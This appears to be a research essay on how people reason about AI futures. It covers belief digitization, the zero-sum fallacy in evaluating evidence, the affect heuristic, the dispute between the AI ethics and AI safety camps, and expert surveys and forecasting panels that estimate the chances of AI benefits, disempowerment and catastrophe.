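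The effect also influenced a real choice. Of 80 people who could enter one of two $20 raffles with equal odds, 65% avoided the one in which a single person had taken seven places. But it did not influence every decision. In a hurricane scenario, people were less concerned about a fixed risk to their own town when another stretch of coast faced a much larger one, but they were just as inclined to evacuate.

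People may settle on a single best guess partly because it is more likely than each alternative. If "benefits only" has a 40% chance and three other AI futures have 20% each, "benefits only" is twice as likely as any of the others and may feel more likely than not, even though there is a 60% chance it won't happen.

### Is one story enough when nobody knows the odds?

The shortcut may not be a plain mistake, because the correct rule requires probabilities that people often don't have. In *Conviction Narrative Theory*, Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett defend relying on a single story under "radical uncertainty", where nobody can list all the outcomes or say how probable they are. Their examples include a couple considering divorce and the head of a toaster company deciding whether to make blenders. According to the theory, people in such situations adopt the story that seems to explain the facts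 best and use it to imagine where each choice would lead, by default picturing one future per choice. They then choose according to how they feel about those futures.

People have practical reasons to reason from a single best guess. Three uncertain steps with two possibilities each produce eight combinations, and few people can keep eight futures in mind. Johnson and Hill point out that someone who can carry only one possibility forward does best to pick the most likely one. Settling on one story also helps people act and keep to a plan. Investors who keep changing their minds lose money on transaction costs, and a couple can repeat the same arguments until the decision no longer matters.

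The theory draws partly on Tuckett's interviews with professional money managers. About 90% told stories about an exceptional opportunity, and 88% told stories that answered a doubt about an investment. The interviews show how managers explain their decisions, but they do not establish that the stories caused those decisions. Johnson and colleagues accept that interviews are not conclusive evidence about how people think.

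Participants ignored possibilities to which the experimenters had just given a 30% or 35% chance, so missing probabilities cannot be the whole explanation for digitization. Defenders of the theory could answer, perhaps rightly, that people bring a habit into the laboratory that serves them well outside it, but these experiments don't test that.

Not knowing the exact odds is also a poor reason to ignore a possibility altogether. Suppose the person in the job-loss example can say only that the chance of fast AI progress is between 20% and 50%. The full calculation then puts the chance of mass job loss between 22% and 40%, and even the low end is more than double the shortcut's 10%. Ignoring a possibility is much easier to defend when people cannot say what it would be like, since they then have nothing to put into the calculation.

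The argument about commitment is sound, but it applies only to action. A government could commit to one employment policy and still use both futures to estimate how many people will lose their jobs. It might then keep some money in reserve, which it would have no reason to do if it assumed progress would be slow.

Johnson and colleagues themselves say that conviction helps only if it does not stop people from learning. In their view, a good decision-maker treats the story as provisionally true, watches for evidence against it, and changes course when that evidence is clear. This approach works for the toaster company, which can test a blender and withdraw it, but it works badly for human disempowerment, which is lasting by definition, so discovering the mistake afterwards would not help. The approach also requires people to keep the alternative in mind, which most participants in the digitization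 experiments failed to do over a few minutes. People who follow a question for months might do better, since events would keep reminding them of the alternative.

### When people do weigh several possibilities

Murphy and colleagues report that about a quarter of their college participants consistently weighed several possibilities without help. Small changes to the task can also help a great deal. In their first experiment, one group named the child most likely to have drawn a figure and gave the probability that their choice was right. The other group wrote down a probability for every child. Participants took several children into account in 34% of predictions in the first group and 69% in the second.

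Stressing the uncertainty helps less. In *Category-based predictions* (1996), Ross and Murphy emphasised that the classification was uncertain, and people still relied on one category. Participants sometimes used several when the feature they had to predict was associated with the less likely category, but they did not continue to do so on their next prediction. Murphy and colleagues similarly conclude that it helps to have several categories in mind when making a prediction, and that people don't need to understand the principle. That is a reason to write the alternatives down each time. Exercises that prompt people to consider alternatives have a similar aim.

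But writing down probabilities does not always work. Participants in the third snail study and in three of the share-price experiments also rated both possibilities, but still ignored the less likely one. The drawings may have been easier because people could see all the squares and count the colours, whereas with the snails they had to work out what "occasionally" and "usually" implied. People did use both causes in the sixth snail study, where they had numbers for how likely each cause was and how often bacteria came with it. In the job-loss example, that would mean writing down all four figures, since the 60% and 40% alone might not be enough.

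The participants in these experiments judged snails, drawings, share prices and raffle tickets rather than AI futures. They usually considered two possibilities and had no personal stake, and many were given only words, not numbers. Forecasters who write out numbers for each AI future are more like the participants in the sixth snail study, so they may make the mistake less often.

The subject matter could also make a difference. Johnson and colleagues cite studies in which people did reason from several possibilities when one involved danger or a moral violation, and others suggesting that expertise may help people do so. If danger has the same effect in predictions about AI, people might keep an unlikely catastrophe in mind but overlook an equally unlikely boom.

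## Why compatible futures are treated as rivals

In the snail and share-price experiments, the possibilities excluded each other, and people went wrong by forgetting the less likely one. Large benefits and human disempowerment can both happen, and people can keep both in mind but still wrongly assume that whatever makes one more likely makes the other less likely. Researchers have found this error in judgements about medical tests and criminal evidence. Feelings may have a similar effect, since people who like a technology tend to rate it as both useful and safe. People are also under pressure to take sides in public arguments about AI, which can make two compatible worries look like competing ones.

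### Evidence that fits two explanations

Suppose a screening test comes back positive for 90% of people with a serious disease, and also for 90% of people with a common harmless condition. A positive result is still evidence of the disease, though it is tempting to dismiss it as uninformative. Norman Fenton, who co-wrote the main study of this mistake, explains the error in a blog post, *New paper shows how and why important evidence is ignored in medicine* (2019). If each condition affects 5% of people and the test gives a false positive 10% of the time, a positive result raises the chance of each condition from 5% to about 25%.

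*The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation* (Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado, 2019) argues that people misjudge evidence because they treat support as a fixed amount that two explanations have to share. On that assumption, evidence for one explanation must count against the other, so evidence that fits both equally well supports neither. This reasoning is correct only if the explanations are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one of them is true.

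Rounder numbers make it easier to see where the extra probability comes from. Take two independent hypotheses that each have a 20% chance of being true. A piece of evidence is certain to appear if either is true, and has a 10% chance of appearing if neither is. Here is what happens in 1,000 equally likely worlds:

| | All worlds | Worlds where the evidence appears |
|---|---|---|
| Both hypotheses true | 40 | 40 |
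| Only the first true | 160 | 160 |
| Only the second true | 160 | 160 |
| Neither true | 640 | 64 |
| Total | 1,000 | 424 |

The first hypothesis is true in 200 of the 424 worlds where the evidence appears, so its probability rises from 20% to 47%. The second rises by the same amount. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same answer:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence) = 1 × 0.20 / 0.424 ≈ 0.47

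Both hypotheses become more likely because the evidence rules out most of the cases in which neither is true. If exactly one of them had to be true and each began at 50%, there would be no such cases to rule out, and both would stay at 50%.

Forgetting "neither" causes a larger error here than forgetting "both". If the two hypotheses could not both be true but each still started with a 20% chance, the evidence would raise each to 43%. So the same evidence can make each of two incompatible hypotheses more likely, as long as both could be false.

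People do have some reason to see rivalry here. Once the evidence has appeared, learning that the first hypothesis is true would lower the probability of the second from 47% back to 20%, because the first already explains the evidence. Shengelia and Lagnado (2021), in *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?*, describe this pattern, known as explaining away, and distinguish it from the zero-sum fallacy. Confirming one explanation makes the other less likely, but the original evidence still supports both.

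### How often people make the mistake

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cross-Examining Our “Fixed Pie” Approach to Truth*, Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado first tested 49 participants on four scenarios. In one, the question was whether Ann had handled explosives or, as she claimed, a deck of cards. A chemical test had a 94% chance of coming back positive in either case. Participants who saw a positive result correctly answered that it supported both claims on only 40% of trials, and about as often they answered that they could not tell.

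Participants who saw a negative result were right more than 80% of the time. A negative result counts against both claims for the same reason that a positive one counts in favour of both, so the logic alone can't have been too hard. People seem more willing to count evidence against two explanations at once than to count it in favour of both.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked 193 people how confident they were in their answers, to check whether "cannot tell" was just a way of expressing doubt. One case involved an athlete whose positive drug test could have come from steroids or from a soy drink. People who answered "cannot tell" were as confident as those who answered correctly, which suggests that they had decided the result was irrelevant. Half of the participants also read that the athlete might have done neither. That possibility makes the evidence informative, but mentioning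 it barely improved people's answers.

In the third experiment, with 201 people, stating the false-positive rate made no meaningful difference. The association reports that people did slightly better after reading that the two explanations could not both be true. This may be a slip, because *Zero-sum reasoning in information selection* (Pilditch, Liefgreen and Lagnado, 2019) says the experiments warned people against assuming that the explanations were mutually exclusive. The right answer is the same with either wording, as long as both explanations might be false.

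Pilditch, Liefgreen and Lagnado also examined whether the fallacy affects which evidence people look for. Their 178 participants each read four cases, including an arson investigation and a possible brain tumour, and chose between two tests of a target hypothesis. One test could also come back positive because of a second cause named in the story. The other had no named second cause, though it could still give false alarms. People chose the test with one named cause 54% of the time and the one with two 35% of the time, and otherwise called the tests equal.

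Avoiding the two-cause test could mean choosing a less informative test. In one version, the target and the second cause each had a 10% chance of being true, and a positive result on the two-cause test would have raised the target's probability to about 50%. For some participants, the single-cause test gave false alarms 20% of the time, so a positive result would have raised the target's probability to only 31%. For others, the false-alarm rate was 1%, which made the single-cause test the better choice. Across both groups, 61% chose the single-cause test, while calculations from participants' own starting probabilities favoured the two-cause test in 67% of cases.

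But zero-sum thinking cannot explain all the errors. In another version, each hypothesis had a 50% chance, and the same kind of calculation favoured the single-cause test 96% of the time. Only 59% of participants picked it. Some participants may just have struggled with the numbers.

Attempts to repeat the original finding have had mixed results. In *Competing causal debates and the influence of source credibility on belief revision*, George and Madsen (2023) tried to reproduce the first experiment with 16 participants and failed. They found the fallacy in 53 people who read new cases with the same logical structure, and again in 101 people who also learned how credible the sources were. The failure is weak evidence against the effect because the sample was so small. But the successful experiments used different stories from the failed one, so the size of the error may depend on the story.

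People do better in some settings. Shengelia and Lagnado gave 127 people a case, based on a real one, in which a child's bleeding could have come from abuse or from a rare blood disorder. After each piece of evidence, participants gave a separate percentage for each cause. Some of the evidence, such as bruising, fitted both. Overall, participants moved their estimates in the right direction, although often by the wrong amount. Perhaps it helped that they had a separate scale for each cause and did not have to say whether the evidence "supported" one of them.

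Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Competing Causes* (Lagnado, 2021) finds that legal experts make the mistake as well as lay people. Fenton recalls cases where DNA from a crime scene did not match the defendant. Prosecutors and forensic experts dismissed the mismatch because a poor sample could equally well have produced it, but the mismatch still made it somewhat less likely that the defendant had been there.

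Pilditch sees practical value in assuming that exactly one of two explanations is true. The assumption leaves two cases to consider instead of four, and someone with plenty of other evidence may lose little by ignoring the ambiguous items. Unlike belief digitization, this shortcut still considers each explanation and ignores only the possibilities that both are true or that neither is.

Someone might make the same mistake about AI. Suppose AI systems suddenly become much more capable, and such a jump is twice as likely (an invented figure) in worlds with large benefits, disempowerment or both as in worlds with neither. In the running example, benefits have a 60% chance and disempowerment 30%, so news of the jump should raise benefits to 71% and disempowerment to 35%. Someone who commits the zero-sum fallacy would leave both figures unchanged, reasoning that the news fits either outcome equally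 well.

But the experiments match this case only loosely. Their hypotheses were possible causes of evidence that had already appeared, whereas a jump in AI's abilities would help cause the later outcomes. People may find it easier to accept that one cause has two effects than that one piece of evidence supports two explanations.

### Why liked technologies seem safe

A person can also set benefits against dangers without reasoning about evidence. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that the riskier people judge an activity to be, the less beneficial they tend to think it is. This pattern was linked to how favourably they viewed the activity overall. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people first feel that something is good or bad, then use that feeling to judge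 its risks and benefits instead of weighing the pros and cons. This shortcut is called the affect heuristic. Someone who likes mobile phones, for example, would rate them as both useful and safe.

Finucane and colleagues argue that risk and benefit probably rise together in reality. Very useful things may be safe or dangerous, but society tends to ban things that are dangerous and useless, so the risky activities that remain mostly have large benefits. This argument is reasonable for cars and pesticides, but it applies much less to future uses of AI, because society has not yet had the chance to ban any of them.

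Another possible explanation for the pattern is that people asked about an activity's benefit carefully subtract its risk and report what is left. Finucane and colleagues tried to rule this out by making people hurry, since careful subtraction takes longer than having a feeling. They asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as alcohol, air travel and nuclear power. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit.

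For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation across people between risk and benefit ratings. A correlation runs from −1, where one rating always falls as the other rises, to +1, where they always rise together. The average correlation was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it, and the correlation was more negative under pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcohol, it went from 0.07 to −0.71.

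This fits the affect heuristic better than careful subtraction, but the evidence from this experiment is modest. The groups had only 26 and 28 people, and the 23 results are not independent because the same people rated every item. Finucane and colleagues also correlated each person's risk and benefit ratings across items, leaving out the extremes, cigarettes and solar power. The average correlations were −0.33 and −0.45, a difference of borderline significance. Their second experiment added support, because information meant to make people feel better or worse about a technology, such as nuclear power, changed their ratings of both its risks and its benefits.

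### Ratings of 71 AI projections

Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University found the same pattern in opinions about AI. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people who matched the German population on characteristics such as age and education. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short projections about the next ten years, which included "AI improves our health" and "AI is misused by criminals". They used six-point scales to rate how likely each projection was, how risky for them personally, how useful and how positive overall. For *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), the same team put the projections to 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany.

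The researchers averaged each person's 15 ratings and compared the averages across people. Those who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. The difference between the groups is probably not due to chance in sampling, and it may mean that experts judge risk and benefit more separately. But the team recruited experts partly through its own contacts, and the experts answered in English while the public answered in German, so expertise may not be the only cause.

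These figures are correlations across people, so they don't measure whether anyone thinks one future can contain both large benefits and serious harm. Suppose three people rate AI's benefits and risks on the six-point scales. The first gives 6 for benefit and 4 for risk, the second gives 5 and 5, and the third gives 4 and 6. The correlation is −1, the strongest possible, yet all three rate both above the midpoint and could easily expect a future with plenty of each.

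The survey's design could also have produced part of the correlation. A participant who happened to receive several projections about crime and surveillance would give high average risk ratings and low average benefit ratings, whatever they thought of AI in general. Across the 71 projections, the public's average risk and benefit ratings had a correlation of −0.52. Much of that may come from what the projections describe, since better health sounds useful and safe, while criminal misuse sounds dangerous and useless. These outcomes are compatible, because AI could improve hospitals and help fraudsters in the same year.

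Other results from the survey suggest that people do expect a mixture. The public rated self-driving cars and criminal misuse of AI as the two most likely projections. People who thought the projections more likely to come true also tended to see AI as both riskier and more useful, although these links were weak (0.21 and 0.14). On average, the experts rated both the risks and the benefits above the midpoint.

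The affect heuristic can still distort a forecast of two compatible outcomes, because it changes how likely each one seems. Suppose a liking for AI leads someone to lower the probability of human disempowerment from 30% to 10%. The probability of both benefits and disempowerment can then be at most 10%, half the 20% in the running example. That person would give too little weight to futures that contain both, even if they accepted that the two are fully compatible.

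### The "AI ethics" and "AI safety" camps

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also worry about AI. They said the letter dwelt on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

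Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, use this quarrel to introduce the supposed conflict between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". In the stereotype, the ethics camp cares about harms such as bias and inequality and thinks their causes lie in society, while the safety camp cares about human extinction and treats it as a technical problem. The names are also misleading, because reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety matter for the people it affects. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms.

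Political scientists call it "ideological sorting" when opinions line up into mutually exclusive groups. As sorting increases, a statement about one issue starts to signal a position on another, so someone who complains about biased hiring software may seem to be denying that AI could escape human control. Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting encourages stereotypes and leaves less room for people whose views cut across the groups. In their account, the two camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many views about AI. Both camps support regulation, often the same proposals, and both doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously enough.

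Bristow and colleagues consider the likelihood of AI systems that humans cannot control to be one of the main disagreements between the safety and ethics camps. Many in the safety camp expect such systems eventually, while many in the ethics camp think the chance is negligible. The camps also disagree about whose interests should come first and whether money spent on one problem is taken from the other. But none of these disagreements requires anyone to think that the two kinds of harm exclude each other. A researcher could expect AI to increase discrimination and later cause extinction, and still want every grant to go to one of the two problems.

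A dispute about priorities can sound like a dispute about the future. As *Big bang, low bar* recounts, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Present risks are not evidence against a future disaster. They are a reason to stop discussing one only if the discussion gets in the way of dealing with present risks, or if the disaster is too unlikely to discuss. The editorial also called such talk fearmongering, so its case did not rest only on the existence of present risks.

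The belief that one cause can gain attention only at another's expense is a zero-sum belief about resources, which differs from the zero-sum fallacy about evidence. In a review of research on such beliefs, Davidai (2023) links them to feelings of threat, real or imagined scarcity, and a lack of deliberation. They can also be correct. If a regulator has only ten inspectors, those it sends to check hiring software cannot check the security of AI labs at the same time.

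### Warnings about extinction and worries about the present

Critics of the safety camp often say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that are already happening. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* raised the same concern about stories of superintelligence, even though they considered the subject important. If the critics are right, hearing such warnings should make people less worried about present harms.

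*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024, that tested the claim in its title. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

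Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. Participants who read the existential headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential risks higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

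The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the study's many comparisons.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
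| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes were increases, although only the first was clearly more than chance. The single decrease is the best evidence for the critics. Its p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it concerned how much present harms would matter, which is close to what the critics have in mind. The decrease did not reappear in the third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check their earlier results, with more people and with every participant rating every statement.

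Participants were also more worried about the present than about extinction. In the third experiment, they rated present harms as more likely than existential risks and roughly equal in impact. Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

Reading five headlines and answering a questionnaire cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, and the experiments don't show how institutions respond. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings about extinction could still affect funding and regulators' attention, even if individuals stay just as worried about present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the broader claim of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to present harms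 has held steady or grown alongside discussion of existential risk. This is evidence against a large distraction effect, but there could still be a smaller one, since attention to present harms might have grown faster without that discussion.

### How much of this researchers have tested on AI

The clearest evidence that people treat compatible possibilities as mutually exclusive comes from questions about explosives, doping and similar subjects. The variety of topics makes it plausible that the zero-sum fallacy extends to AI, but none of the participants judged AI futures. The results with real legal material also suggest that the error is far from universal. The German survey and the quarrel between the camps do concern AI, but they show how people feel about it and what they want others to work on, which is weaker evidence about whether people think two outcomes can coexist.

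Hoes and Gilardi came closest to a direct test, and their participants did not worry less about one harm after reading about another. However, the study compared two harms, and people may find a harm and a benefit harder to combine. The affect heuristic would predict the small increases in the table, because someone who feels worse about AI after reading about extinction might well worry more about bias too. It would also predict that the same headlines make AI's benefits seem smaller. The claim that people treat benefits and disempowerment as rivals is therefore mostly an inference from research on other topics.

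A survey could test whether people treat compatible futures as rivals by asking for the probability of large benefits, the probability of human disempowerment and the probability of both. Answers of 70%, 50% and 0% would prove a mistake, because two outcomes with probabilities of 70% and 50% must occur together at least 20% of the time. Answers of 60%, 30% and 0% would not, because the person might expect disempowerment to come through extinction before the benefits arrive. Researchers could also tell participants about a jump in AI's abilities and see whether they raise both estimates, raise one and lower the other, or leave both unchanged.

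## What surveys show about belief in good and bad AI outcomes

Researchers who survey opinion on AI rarely ask how likely it is that large benefits and human disempowerment will both happen. They usually ask people to divide 100% between good and bad outcomes, to say whether benefits outweigh risks, or to rate risks and benefits separately. The same person can look optimistic or pessimistic depending on which question a survey uses.

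### Dividing 100% between good and bad

The best-known survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version in October 2025.

Participants judged the overall long-run impact on humanity, assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They spread 100% over five possibilities, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely bad outcome. Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely good one. 64% of participants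 gave some probability to both extremes. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

These answers show that most researchers were unsure how good or bad AI's overall impact would be, but they don't show that researchers expected a mixture of good and bad outcomes. Each option described AI's overall impact, so participants were dividing the 100% between alternatives. Someone certain that AI would bring both large benefits and disempowerment could not record that belief. They had to decide how good such a world would be overall, and might have put all 100% in the middle of the scale, the same answer as someone certain that AI would make little difference.

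Participants also estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in a separate question that did not mention benefits. Grace and colleagues gave different random groups different wordings:

| What causes extinction or disempowerment | Participants | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
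| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause disempowerment, so the probability in the last row should not be higher than the one in the first. Each person saw only one wording, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely.

The mean of 16.2% in the first row is also well above the 9% for "extremely bad", although the five-way question assumed that the powerful machines would exist and the other question did not. Perhaps some researchers thought a loss of human control over the future was compatible with people living well enough for the outcome not to be extremely bad. Or perhaps people give each outcome a smaller number when they have to divide 100% among five. Grace and colleagues point to the similar medians and suggest that most people who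 answered "extremely bad" had extinction or disempowerment in mind. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

The answers are now more than three years old. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* from late 2025 lists those results only as "coming soon".

### Did the questions create the worry?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Only 15% of the people invited took the survey, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer.

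A large group of committed activists among the respondents can't explain the median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts points out that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people left when extinction came up. Participants who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

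This reply works less well against Dietterich's own complaint. People who have barely considered a subject may be especially likely to let the question influence their answer. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording can matter enormously, citing a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' training with numbers might make them somewhat less susceptible to such effects.

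*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an event at Harvard University answered a version of the same question. Before the event, their median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. But the attendees had chosen to come, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and read a question with an added note about "unimpeded" AI progress. They also answered more than two years later, after AI had become much more capable. Nobody can tell from the two surveys how much each difference contributed to the gap.

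### Asking which side outweighs the other

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. Of those researchers, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9% said that the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%.

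Someone who answers "balanced" may expect enormous benefits and enormous harms, or very little of either. A question about balance also can't show why two groups differ. Other questions in the same surveys suggest that the British public mainly sees less good in AI than researchers do, rather than more harm. Choosing from lists of possible effects, researchers and the public picked the same top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

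O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named an existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives, and it does show that few researchers consider extinction their top worry.

But someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 survey, 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That figure and the 3% could both be accurate even if the same people had answered both questions. Quoting only the 58% makes researchers seem far more frightened than quoting only the 3%.

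The two teams also criticize each other's work. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking experts for probabilities reveals very little about their uncertainty. This is hard to accept, because the 64% who gave some probability to both extremes were expressing uncertainty. AI Impacts objects that only 4% of those invited answered O'Donovan's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but they count everyone who started the survey. Their final results include 4,260 of the 99,516 people they invited, or about 4%.

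### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and asks the same panelists new questions about AI roughly every month. They include computer scientists, AI company staff, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts would therefore have remained quite unsure even if they had all agreed.

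Many of the panel's questions refer to three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid one, AI outperforms every human software engineer, develops new cancer cures on its own and writes novels good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. The moderate scenario falls between them.

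The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each AI progress scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the first results in November 2025, originally misreported these figures as the probabilities experts gave the scenarios.

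Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including a blogger who writes as titotal, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster can expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and give that candidate a 90% chance of victory. In the same way, a panelist who predicts that 23% will choose "rapid" could hold quite different beliefs about AI. The expected share is:

expected share = P(rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid + P(not rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it is not

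Suppose one panelist thinks that 70% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and that nobody would choose it otherwise. An answer of 23% then implies a 33% chance of rapid progress. Another panelist thinks that 60% would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and that 20% would choose it even if progress were not. For that panelist, the same answer implies a 7.5% chance.

One of the report's authors replied that progress of this kind has no objective measure, so the institute asked people to predict the panel's later verdict because it could score and reward those predictions. The author also argued that the average could still be read as the probability that the rapid scenario will match reality best. That would be true if the panel were certain to vote unanimously, but experts already disagree about what current AI can do. The institute then corrected the report and the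 announcement, which now describe 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

Critics also complained that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress and that panelists could not choose "none of these". The author answered that panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covers any slower future. This reply is sound, and it means that each possible future belongs under exactly one of the three options. But panelists may disagree about where to put a mixed future, such as one in which AI excels at mathematics while robots still struggle with dishes.

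### Faster progress raises both risks and benefits

The panel gave conditional forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios in two surveys in 2026. In the first, panelists answered between 19 May and 10 June, estimating the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The second survey, which ran until 7 July, covered benefits, and its results appeared in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The table gives the median expert's forecasts.

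| Forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

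In these forecasts, rapid AI progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely and adds ten years to American lives. Experts expect advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, more than double their recent rate. But in the same scenario, they see about a 25% chance that two more of the world's largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

In these forecasts, some benefits do not spread widely. The median expert expects developing economies to grow by close to 6% in 2050 even with rapid AI progress, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a 0-to-10 scale in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are only about 5.5 or 5.6, whatever the speed of AI progress. Some panelists argued that the new wealth would not reach most people, or that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose".

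If speed raises the chance of both large benefits and catastrophe, they will tend to occur in the same worlds more often than their separate probabilities suggest. Suppose that slow and rapid progress are equally likely and that the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 10%, as in the table. Suppose also that large benefits have a 40% chance if progress is slow and 80% if it is rapid (invented figures), and that the two outcomes are independent once the speed is known. Then:

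P(both) = 0.5 × (0.40 × 0.02) + 0.5 × (0.80 × 0.10) = 0.044

The overall chances are 60% for benefits and 6% for catastrophe, so multiplying them would give a 3.6% chance of both, below the correct 4.4%. The difference would shrink or reverse if catastrophes usually came early enough to prevent the benefits. The panel did not forecast how likely the benefits would be if a catastrophe happened, so its answers don't show which effect is stronger.

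The forecasts also don't determine the overall chance of catastrophe. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs and assume that the risk under moderate progress falls between the risks in the other two scenarios, the chance by 2100 is between 2% and 10%. Narrowing that range requires probabilities for the three scenarios, which is the main practical reason not to mistake the 23% vote share for a probability.

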